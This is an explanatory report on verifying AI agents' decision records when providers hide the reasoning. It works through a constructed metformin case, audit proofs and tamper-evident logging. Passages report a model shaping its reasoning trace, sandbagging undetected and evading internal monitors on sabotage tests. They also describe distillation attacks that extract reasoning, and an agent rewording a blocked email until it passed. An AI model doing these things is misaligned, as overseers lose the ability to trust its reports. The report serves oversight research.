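# Checking whether AI agents' decision records are complete and faithful when their reasoning is hidden

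## What a decision record contains and why the reasoning behind it is hidden

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a chart, runs a test or sends a message. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there until it has finished.

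A decision record is a structured entry for one decision that the agent makes. It contains the action, the justification, the evidence, the alternatives that the agent rejected and a confidence score. People who did not watch the agent work, such as auditors, regulators or doctors taking over a patient's care, rely on these records. But the agent usually writes the record itself, and the company that supplies the model usually withholds the reasoning that the model generated before it acted, so an auditor has to rely on the agent's own account of the decision.

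*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys what other fields mean by accountability and takes from the political scientist Schedler a distinction between two senses of the word "account". A financial account holds detailed information prepared to a fixed standard. A narrative account is a "legitimating tale", which excuses or justifies what somebody did. Officials in ancient Athens gave narrative accounts when they defended their conduct before the assembly, as they had to do ten times a year. A decision record mixes the two. A laboratory value in the record is a financial account, while a sentence that starts with "because" is closer to a narrative one, so an auditor needs different methods to check each.

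### Three traces and who writes them

The execution log is the list of tool calls and their results. The model writes each request, but the surrounding software records that it was sent and what came back. The log can therefore show that the agent opened a document, but not how the agent used it.

A self-report is any part of the record that the agent wrote about its own work, such as the justification, the list of rejected alternatives, the confidence figure or running commentary. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to how its Claude models reason, several recent models can write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, covering what they just found and what they will do next. The model can skip any of these updates, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, so they are not a full history.

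The reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. In it the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. Auditors would like to see the trace because, although the model writes it too, it does so to work through the problem rather than to report to anyone. The provider decides who can see it.

An independent record is separate from all three. It covers the same events but is written by a party or system that the agent cannot alter. For example, a mail gateway records every message that passes through it, and a hospital laboratory records every result it issues.

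### A constructed example: stopping metformin

The following case is constructed. No real patient, hospital or agent stands behind it. A hospital agent reviews the medication of a patient who takes metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes that the body clears through the kidneys. The chart includes an eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, on which lower numbers are worse. The hospital also has a formulary, its own list of drugs with rules for their use. The agent leaves this record:

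| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Recommend stopping metformin |
| Justification | The formulary rules out metformin when eGFR is below 30 |
| Evidence | eGFR result of 28; the formulary rule |
| Rejected alternatives | Halve the dose; keep the drug and repeat the test |
| Confidence | 0.9 |

The chart also held a nurse's note that the patient wants to take fewer tablets. The record does not mention it.

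### Complete, accurate, faithful

People judging a decision record can easily confuse its completeness, accuracy and faithfulness. A record is complete if it contains everything it should, including the factors that influenced the decision. It is accurate if the events it describes happened, a property some papers call fidelity. It is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that actually influenced the decision. The requirements for each property depend on the field.

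The action field is accurate if the agent did recommend stopping the drug and did not enter the order itself. To be complete, the field must also include any other steps the agent took, such as cancelling a repeat prescription or sending the pharmacy a message. Faithfulness barely applies here, since the field gives no reason for the action.

The evidence is accurate if the laboratory system holds an eGFR of 28 for this patient on the relevant date, and if the rule is in the edition of the formulary in force at the time. It is complete if it includes everything relevant to the decision. An earlier and much higher eGFR would matter, for example, because it could mean that the loss of kidney function was temporary. The evidence is faithful if the recommendation depended on it. If the same chart had shown an eGFR of 55, an agent that relied on the result should have kept the drug.

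The nurse's note makes it hard to tell whether the justification is faithful. The agent may never have opened the note, may have opened it and made the same recommendation it would have made anyway, or may have made a different recommendation because of it. Every sentence in the record is true in all three cases, but the justification is unfaithful only in the third. The execution log can show whether the agent opened the note, but not whether the note changed the recommendation. Completeness is a slightly different question. If a hospital requires its agents to record patients' wishes whether or not those wishes affect the outcome, the record is incomplete in all three cases.

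The list of alternatives is a claim about how the agent decided. Listing "halve the dose" as a rejected option implies that the agent considered it, but the log may contain no evidence of this unless the agent looked up a dosing table. To be complete, the list must also include every other option the agent considered, such as asking a kidney specialist. It is faithful only if the agent considered the two listed options and rejected them for the reasons implied. A model can instead decide to stop the drug and then add two plausible options it never considered, because the form has a box for them.

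A single decision cannot show whether a confidence figure of 0.9 is right, so the relevant standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often such decisions prove right. If the agent attaches 0.9 to a hundred recommendations, about ninety should prove right. A complete entry would also specify what the 0.9 refers to, since confidence that the eGFR is below 30 and confidence that stopping is best for the patient are different quantities. The figure is faithful if it reflects the uncertainty that governed the agent's behaviour. An agent close to referring the case to a doctor should not record 0.9.

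A record can have one of the three properties and lack another. Suppose the true result was 38, but the agent misread it as 28 and recommended stopping for that reason. The record is then faithful but inaccurate. If the result was 28 and the rule exists, but the agent recommended stopping because the patient dislikes tablets, the record is accurate but unfaithful. An auditor who checks the laboratory value will catch the misreading, but won't detect that the stated reason in the second case wasn't the real one.

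The case is harder if each factor was enough on its own. The formulary rule is strict, so the agent would have recommended stopping metformin even without the note, and perhaps it would also have done so for a patient with an eGFR of 31 who had asked for fewer tablets. There may then be no single reason for the recommendation. The note might still explain a part of the decision that the rule does not cover, such as why the agent did not propose another tablet in place of metformin.

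Auditors worry most about what philosophers and psychologists call post-hoc rationalisation, which is explaining a decision afterwards with a plausible reason that didn't cause it. This does not require an intention to deceive. An agent that fills in the form at the end of its work has the chart, the formulary and its own recommendation in front of it, and must justify the recommendation. The formulary rule is the obvious reason to give, whatever the actual cause was. But a reason written afterwards can still be the true one, so timing alone doesn't prove that the record is unfaithful.

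A model asked to record an earlier decision may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide for GPT-5.5 and related models, describes a conversation in which the visible inputs and outputs carry over from one turn to the next but the reasoning is discarded. Anthropic also strips the reasoning of earlier turns on older Claude models, though its recent models keep it by default. So if a hospital asks for the record in a later message, the model may have to work out a justification from the same material that any outsider would have. The same applies when an auditor asks a follow-up question, such as whether the nurse's note mattered. The agent's answer is another self-report, which needs checking like the rest.

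### Why the auditor cannot read the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide the full reasoning trace from their customers, though the details differ. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw text. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, or accept an empty field, which is the default on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic does send the full trace, but in encrypted form, in a field named "signature". The customer's software has to send this field back unchanged while the agent is using tools, so that the model can continue its reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna, a developer, describes looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk, and finding a signature of 600 characters and no text.

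OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning either. Developers must opt in to receive a summary, and they can get the reasoning itself only as encrypted items to pass along with the next request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step carries an encrypted signature, but the summary is optional and may be empty, for instance because the model did not reason long enough to generate one. OpenAI and Google do report how many tokens (word fragments) of reasoning the model produced, so a hospital could learn the length of the reasoning behind a recommendation to stop metformin without being able to read it.

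Models that anyone can download are an exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give the full trace to whoever runs them, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users.

Providers' main argument for hiding reasoning is that competitors could use it to copy their models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can do it without permission, and reasoning traces are especially good training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot tried at one stage to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces,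 and DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step.

That last technique creates a problem for auditors, who would ask for nearly the same thing. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse requests that try to elicit their internal reasoning in the response text. Asking an agent to justify a decision on a form is a milder request, but a hospital that instructs its agent to write out its full reasoning could trigger a safeguard meant to stop people from copying the model.

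A related safeguard limits how auditors can rerun a case. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that preceded that reasoning. On the models and accounts covered by the new rule, the interface now returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier messages, tools or instructions, unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. An auditor therefore cannot delete the nurse's note from the middle of a saved session and have the model continue with its earlier reasoning intact. The auditor can still run the whole case again from the start on an altered chart.

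The evidence for the copying argument comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping its reasoning closed and used its own data to attribute the campaigns to particular laboratories. The threat is still plausible, and the measures fit it, but copying does not explain every decision to hide reasoning. When Google replaced the full reasoning in its Gemini app with summaries and developers protested, a senior product manager told them that the change was "purely cosmetic", VentureBeat reported. He said that very few users read the reasoning and that the app looked cleaner without it.

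Privacy is another reason to hide the reasoning. Anthropic notes that reasoning blocks can contain private information, and that encryption hides it when somebody shares or leaks a transcript. In the metformin case, the trace might repeat much of the patient's chart, including diagnoses unrelated to the kidneys. The organisation that operates the agent can also have its own reasons. OpenAI advises against showing raw traces to end users partly because they might reveal rules in the operator's instructions to the model. A firm that sells a medication agent to hospitals may well regard those instructions as a trade secret.

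All of these barriers apply to outsiders. The provider can read the traces, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of full runs, including the reasoning, among the company's safeguards for internal development and deployment. A contract or a law could in principle give auditors access to the text the provider already has.

### Why access would not settle the matter

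If the hospital obtained the full trace and found a line saying that the patient wants fewer tablets, so stopping is the better choice, the auditor would have strong evidence that the record left out something that mattered. Finding no such line would be much weaker evidence that the record was complete, because the model generates the trace as text and may not include every influence on its decision. In experiments that planted hints in prompts, models have sometimes used a hint without mentioning it in their traces.

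The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. When it released the model on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its trace is less able to tell what the model is doing. OpenAI found Astra better able to control what appears in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. The system card, the technical document accompanying the release, describes the drop in monitorability as a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

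OpenAI's caveats matter for a case like the metformin one. The findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, which nobody tells a medication agent to do. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI saw no sign of steganography, the hiding of one message inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A medication check against a single threshold might well be such a task, so this inference is less reassuring for hospitals than it sounds. The results show that a capable model can shape its trace without the reader noticing, though not that any particular trace is unfaithful. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

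The same limit applies to a measurement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, which the company calls metagaming. In a correction on 9 September, it stressed that the measurement covers only what the model writes in its trace. Metagaming that the model doesn't write down goes uncounted, just as a nurse's note could influence a recommendation without being mentioned in the trace.

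The trend may continue. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the computation can happen without producing text. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning steps became wholly opaque. Their objection was not necessarily that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

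Most auditors who receive anything will receive a summary of the trace written by another model. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model determines whether a passing remark about tablets counts as one. Summaries of progress updates also look exactly like summaries of reasoning in the same output, so a reader can mistake a note written for an audience as the reasoning itself.

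### Checks that work from outside

An auditor without the trace can still check the metformin record in three ways. In reconciliation, the auditor compares the agent's record with an independent one, the hospital's order system. Looking in the order system for every action the agent reported finds invented entries, and looking in the agent's record for every action in the order system finds missing ones. In a source check, the auditor consults the laboratory system and the formulary to see whether the result is 28 and whether the rule reads as the agent claims. An integrity check shows whether anyone has altered the entries since the agent wrote them, but it can't detect that the agent left an entry out.

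Checking whether a record is faithful requires experiments. In a perturbation test, the auditor reruns the case with one input changed. If removing the nurse's note changes the recommendation from "stop" to "halve the dose", the note mattered and the record should have mentioned it. If raising the eGFR to 55 changes nothing, the stated justification is in doubt. The test measures how sensitive the decision is to each input, but it doesn't reveal a motive. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, one changed answer is weak evidence. Repeating the unchanged case many times shows how much the answer varies on its own and whether the agent ever chooses the alternatives it listed. Checking calibration requires a still longer series of past recommendations, each with its stated confidence, and someone other than the agent to judge which turned out to be right.

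## What records can prove, and who must have written them

Reconciliation and source checks compare a decision record with other records, so what they can establish depends on what those other records contain and who wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines this dependence for claims that organisations make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". It sets out what a claim must specify before anyone can check it, and proves that under certain assumptions an agent's own log can never confirm such a claim.

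### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The records must have named writers from whom the auditor can obtain them. "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify any of this, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain. The definition adapts the practice of assurance, in which an accountant tests somebody's statement against set criteria. Before taking the job, the accountant checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

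The firm's statement about emails names no policy, period or record. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once, which somebody reading "a person approves every external email" might not expect.

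An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, this verdict also requires that the record that should hold it be complete for the period. The claim is supported if every recorded action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

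One unapproved email in ten thousand is enough for a verdict of "contradicted". Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality (the accountant's judgement of whether an error is large enough to matter), so a buyer can't tell from that verdict how often the agent breaks the policy.

The approach extends an earlier framework from an overlapping team. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an auditor needs in order to judge a single action, and list five properties:

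- Action recoverability: the log contains the action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database call but omits the query fails here.
- Lifecycle coverage: the log also contains the surrounding phases, such as retries and approvals. If a policy check blocked an email and the agent reworded it until it passed, a log of the final email alone makes a possible evasion look like a clean run.
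- Policy checkability: the log contains the fields that the policy refers to.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace the action back through other agents and tools to whoever requested it.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the log unnoticed.

They prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log holds. This is because a decision needs every required field, and combining entries cannot supply a field that all of them lack. For example, a log format that omits recipients can't be used to check any policy about recipients. If the missing value left no trace elsewhere, no one can recover it later.

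Better recording seems to add little delay. Some of the same researchers built a tool that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, and this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system, and all their evidence comes from their own tools.

### The email case in five states

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence. The records are made up for teaching, and no agent ran. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The gateway also computes a hash of each attachment, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

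In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any domain and that somebody set up an approval step. A configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, all three logs are available for one email. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but supporting the March claim would require the same match for every other delivery.

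State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that Alvarez gave in the chat interface, but it names no grant. The gateway shows the delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. This contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out, but the policy required a grant, and under a draft internet standard on agent identity that Zhao cites, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

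In State D the grant is missing again, but this time the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. This gives an operator a reason to lose inconvenient logs, since losing one can turn a contradiction into an undecidable case. Zhao has the auditor report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping, which reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Zhao leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation.

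In State E, the cryptographic seal on the agent's log verifies. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account, and no grant matches the fourth. Although the fourth email looks like a concealed violation, a person could have sent it from the same account, so it stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the email.

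### Three conditions and their proofs

The proofs use a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave actions out but never enters one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside its control. They accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. If they record an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

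Under this model, an execution log counts as the audited party's own record, not an independent one, if the team that runs the agent also controls the software that captures it.

Everything else follows from one lemma. If two possible histories leave the auditor with exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, then the only correct verdict is "undecidable". The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.

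The first condition is coverage, which means that support requires evidence ruling out an unrecorded violation. Suppose that in one history the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logged them. In a second history, it also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. If the auditor has only the agent's log, the records are identical, so the lemma applies. An omitted email like *c* can be added to any history in which the claim is true, so a sound rule can never return "supported" from the agent's log alone. The argument fails if the auditor also has a gateway's records, because *c* would appear in them.

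Authorization must also be tied to each action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. If only the agent's interface recorded an approval, every record could be the same even if nobody had approved anything. If the server recorded an approval but not the recipient, the records could not rule out that Alvarez approved an email to the firm's lawyer and the agent sent it to the press. In a hospital, a doctor's click on "accept" would show that the doctor approved stopping metformin for this patient only if an independent record stored what the doctor accepted, and even that record would not show what the doctor understood.

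The remaining condition is to test completeness separately from integrity. Omitting an email from the record changes neither the entries the agent signed nor any fingerprint of them held elsewhere. The record passes every integrity check whether or not the agent sent the email, so the coverage argument still applies.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then in every history that fits those records the action occurred without a grant and the claim is false.

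The mathematics is easy, so a critic would do better to attack the assumptions:

- If employees can send the agent's emails through a webmail account that bypasses the gateway, a violation can again occur without changing any independent record, and support is out of reach.
- If the agent's team administers the gateway, the gateway's log is another self-report, and even a contradiction based on it is unsafe.
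- If people share passwords, a recorded approval no longer identifies who gave it.
- If the agent can invent entries, State C may fall apart. The gateway showed a delivery, but the agent's own entry was what established that the agent, rather than a person on the same account, had sent it.

The last assumption is optimistic for language models, and reconciliation exists partly to find invented entries. Records can prove more when the audited party cannot omit actions. If the team cannot change or bypass the software that records each tool call, the log of those calls can support a claim, because the software is in effect an independent writer.

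Soundness is also a demanding standard, since it requires a rule that is never wrong. An agent's log that has matched the gateway for eleven months is reasonable evidence about the twelfth, although the proofs show that it can't provide certainty. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested how well auditors would apply the method.

### What a hash chain detects

Vendors often offer "tamper-proof" logs as an answer to these problems. Most such logs use a hash chain. A hash function, written H below, turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can in practice find a second text that gives it. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. A constructed log for the metformin agent might look like this:

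| Entry | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the patient's chart | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Looked up metformin in the formulary | h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) |
| 3 | Recommended stopping metformin | h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂) |

Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to add that the agent consulted a dosing table, so that "halve the dose" looks like an option it considered. An auditor who recomputes the code for entry 2 gets a different value from the stored h₂. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because h₃ depends on h₂. But cutting off entry 3 leaves the first two entries as a valid chain.

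Anyone can compute the hash function, so a person who controls the log can edit entry 2 and recalculate h₂ and h₃, and the new chain will verify. A digital signature on h₃ stops anyone without the signing key from doing this, but the log's owner usually has the key. Nian and colleagues point out that signing late doesn't help either, because a signature added today cannot show that nobody changed the log yesterday.

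An outside checkpoint closes this gap. When the agent finishes, the software sends h₃ to another party to keep. A rewritten log would end in a different code, and a shortened log would lack the entry the checkpoint covers. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, uses checkpoints because a chain alone doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new one. The time between checkpoints determines how much of the recent log could disappear unnoticed.

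Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that a log's owner can tamper freely with entries that nobody will audit, and can show different versions to different auditors unless the auditors compare the codes they received. To reduce the data an audit needs, Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million then takes 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes.

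Now suppose the agent also cancelled the patient's repeat prescription between entries 2 and 3, but the log has no entry for it. The three entries are the same as they would have been without the cancellation, so h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the same too. The signature is valid and the checkpoint matches. Inspecting the chain cannot reveal the cancellation, because none of the codes depends on it.

Cryptographers knew of this limit long before language models. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a scheme in which the logging machine replaces its secret key after each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't forge earlier entries. But the intruder controls everything the machine writes after that. In an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey later repeated that such logs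 work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. When an agent keeps its own log, the party under audit controls what is written from the first entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a recent system for agents, has the same restriction. It combines hash chains, hash trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain. It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it, and the paper states explicitly that completeness is not a goal.

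In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger that the researchers kept outside aider exposed the false record each time.

### Who could write the second record

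Most agents have no such ledger. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They used a language model to read the code, but a model from another vendor also found none.

Records can have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the software rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This kind of rejection and one other left tool calls out of the records of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs that used GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records indicates that anything is missing.

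A second writer needs to be in the right place to catch a false record. Dai and colleagues logged both the traffic between the agent software and the model, and the programs and file changes on the computer. Both logs mattered when the researchers made the agent software change a failing test result into a passing one before the model saw it. The traffic log contained the same false result that the model saw. The program log contained the test's exit code, the number a program uses to signal success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

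The ledger has limits too. It holds only the exit code for a run's final tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. The ledger's operator could also rewrite it, unless another party has a copy. In this experiment, the model's provider kept copies, and those of all 708 model calls in one set of runs matched the ledger exactly.

Other designs try to make omissions visible. In *HANSARD* (2026), components that the agent cannot influence number each event on a channel, so a jump from 16 to 18 reveals that event 17 is missing. An action on an unmonitored channel gets no number and leaves no gap. In the *Agent Authenticator* (2026) design, a separate component holds the agent's login credentials. Every call that needs them passes through this component, which signs a record of the call. File edits and other local actions need no credentials, so the agent's own software reports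 them, and the log labels them as reported that way. Such labels would be useful in any log, because an auditor could see which entries depend only on reports from the agent's side.

### Identical actions, different reasons

An execution log can contain every tool call and result and still not show why the agent acted. Vispute and Kadam (2026) give an example in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent is investigating why programs cannot connect to a database. In one run it checks the listener, the process that accepts connections, because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer. In another it checks the listener because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and results at that point are the same in both runs.

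Zhao's lemma concerns policies, but the same reasoning applies here. Although the two runs have identical logs, the claim that the agent checked the listener because of the error message is true in only one of them. No sound rule that uses only the log can therefore support or contradict that claim.

Vispute and Kadam draw a more limited conclusion, that nobody can in general reconstruct reasons faithfully in a standard form that allows comparison between runs. They don't claim that recovering reasons is logically impossible. They assume that the analyst can read the full text of every model response, which might contain the reason, though the model may leave it out or rationalise. Their argument is stronger for an auditor who can't read the reasoning and so has less to work with.

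Their remedy is to have the agent record its intent, observation and inference at every step. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that these self-reports may be post-hoc rationalisations, but compare them to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful for audits. Auditors can also roughly check some stated intents against the log. For example, an agent that reports ruling out a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, should have run some test of DNS. If the log shows no such test, that counts against the stated intent. If it does show one, that is only weak evidence for the intent, as in the listener example, where either reason would fit either log.

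Bindschaedler and colleagues take the opposite approach and leave reasoning out of their recorder. They store the action the model proposed instead, because reasoning traces vary between providers and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them.

The two runs differ in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the error message had not contained "TNS", the agent that was working layer by layer would still have checked the listener, while the other might not have. A log of what happened can't show this difference, so the auditor needs a perturbation test.

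### The metformin record, field by field

The same method shows which parts of the metformin record an auditor could settle from records alone.

| Field | Claim to test | Record and writer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent recommended stopping metformin and changed no orders for this patient that day | Order system, run by the hospital | Supported or contradicted |
| Evidence | The eGFR was 28, and the formulary in force contained the rule | Laboratory system; the pharmacy's dated formulary | Supported or contradicted |
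| Justification | The rule was the reason for the recommendation | None | Undecidable from any log |
| Rejected alternatives | The agent considered two other options and rejected them | None | Undecidable from any log |
| Confidence | The recommendation has a 0.9 chance of being right | None for a single decision | Not auditable as stated |

The order system can support the claim in the action field only if every order must pass through it and it identifies the agent rather than a login the whole ward shares. One cancelled prescription under the agent's own credentials would contradict the claim. Without a record of messages, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had also written to the pharmacy.

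The evidence is easier to check, because the claim concerns one number and one rule, and the agent wrote neither. Whether the evidence is complete depends on what the hospital's policy requires. If the policy is to "list every eGFR from the past twelve months", an auditor can check the list against the laboratory system, but "list all relevant results" leaves room for argument about which results are relevant.

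If a policy requires agents to record patients' wishes, and the nurse's note was in the chart before the recommendation, then leaving the note out of the record contradicts a claim of compliance. But whether the note changed the recommendation is undecidable.

Strictly, a claim about the agent's reason does not meet Zhao's definition, because no obtainable record would settle it. The auditor can replace it with a narrower claim that a complete execution log would settle, such as that the agent opened the formulary before it made the recommendation. If the log showed that it did so only afterwards, the justification would look doubtful, but the model might have known the rule from its training or its instructions.

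The log is even less useful for checking the rejected alternatives. A model can consider halving a dose without calling any tool, so the absence of a dosing lookup doesn't contradict a claim that the model considered doing so.

An auditor can check a confidence claim when it covers a series of decisions. For example, the hospital could take all the recommendations that the agent made in March with a stated confidence of 0.9, and claim that a named pharmacist, using criteria fixed in advance, judged at least 85 per cent of them to be right. The auditor would then need the full list of those recommendations from a system that the agent doesn't control, because the agent could otherwise leave out its mistakes.

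## Record formats, legal duties and what a format check misses

The metformin record has one field for rejected alternatives and another for confidence, but the formats that researchers and engineers have proposed for real agents differ on both. A format, or schema, specifies which fields a record must or may contain. Software can then validate a record by checking that it has the required form, but a record that passes can still be almost empty or false.

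### What current formats ask for

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, found more than 25 existing formats for logging automated decisions. None combined the model's output, the rules applied, the links to other systems and the human oversight of the decision. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema records all four in one entry per decision.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning behind an agent's claims. Under its rules, an agent may not save a memory or go ahead with a plan until a record contains a verdict on the claim, such as "accept" or "defer".

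Two other proposals are drafts submitted to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, but neither is a standard. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) requires the system that grants permissions to sign a record of every decision, including refusals, which a log of actions usually omits because no action followed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general log of an agent's tool calls, decisions and errors. That draft expired on 29 September 2026.

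Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log the plans that an agent rejected, but they do not provide a schema. Their guidance appears in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research.

| Format | What an entry covers | Rejected alternatives | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Event Schema | One automated decision | Optional list of alternative outputs | Optional confidence score |
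| TRACE | One claim and the reasoning for it | Key fields for objections to the claim, rather than for rejected actions | Key fields for missing evidence and for bounds on causal estimates |
| Signed Decision Records | One permission, granted or refused | No field | No field |
| Agent Audit Trail | One tool call, decision, error or other event | Optional count | Optional confidence score |
| Singapore Consensus guidance | The agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | Rejected plans | Not mentioned in the logging guidance |

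A schema can include a field for alternatives that software can't always fill. A rule engine works through explicit rules, so a program can copy each one into the log. Solozobov points out that a neural network keeps no separate list of the options it considered. The Decision Event Schema instead records the circumstances of such a system's decision, such as the inputs, the model version and whether a person overrode the result. If an agent built on a neural network lists "halve the dose" as an alternative, that entry is therefore still a self-report, however the schema labels it.

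A later paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), assesses how far four kinds of system could fill the schema's six groups of fields. Rule engines can fill five of the six by construction. AI agents can't fully fill any, partly because they split decisions among sub-agents and outside services that keep separate records. Solozobov, who also created the schema, reached these conclusions by analysis and did not test them on running agents.

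Sharif's count of alternatives is even harder to use than a list, because an auditor who reads "2" doesn't know which two options to look for. The draft also has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning, but an operator who uses a model with hidden reasoning could hash only a summary or the encrypted reasoning.

The Singapore guidance has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues want reasoning traces to include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Developers who build on closed models don't receive those traces, and the traces may omit such influences anyway.

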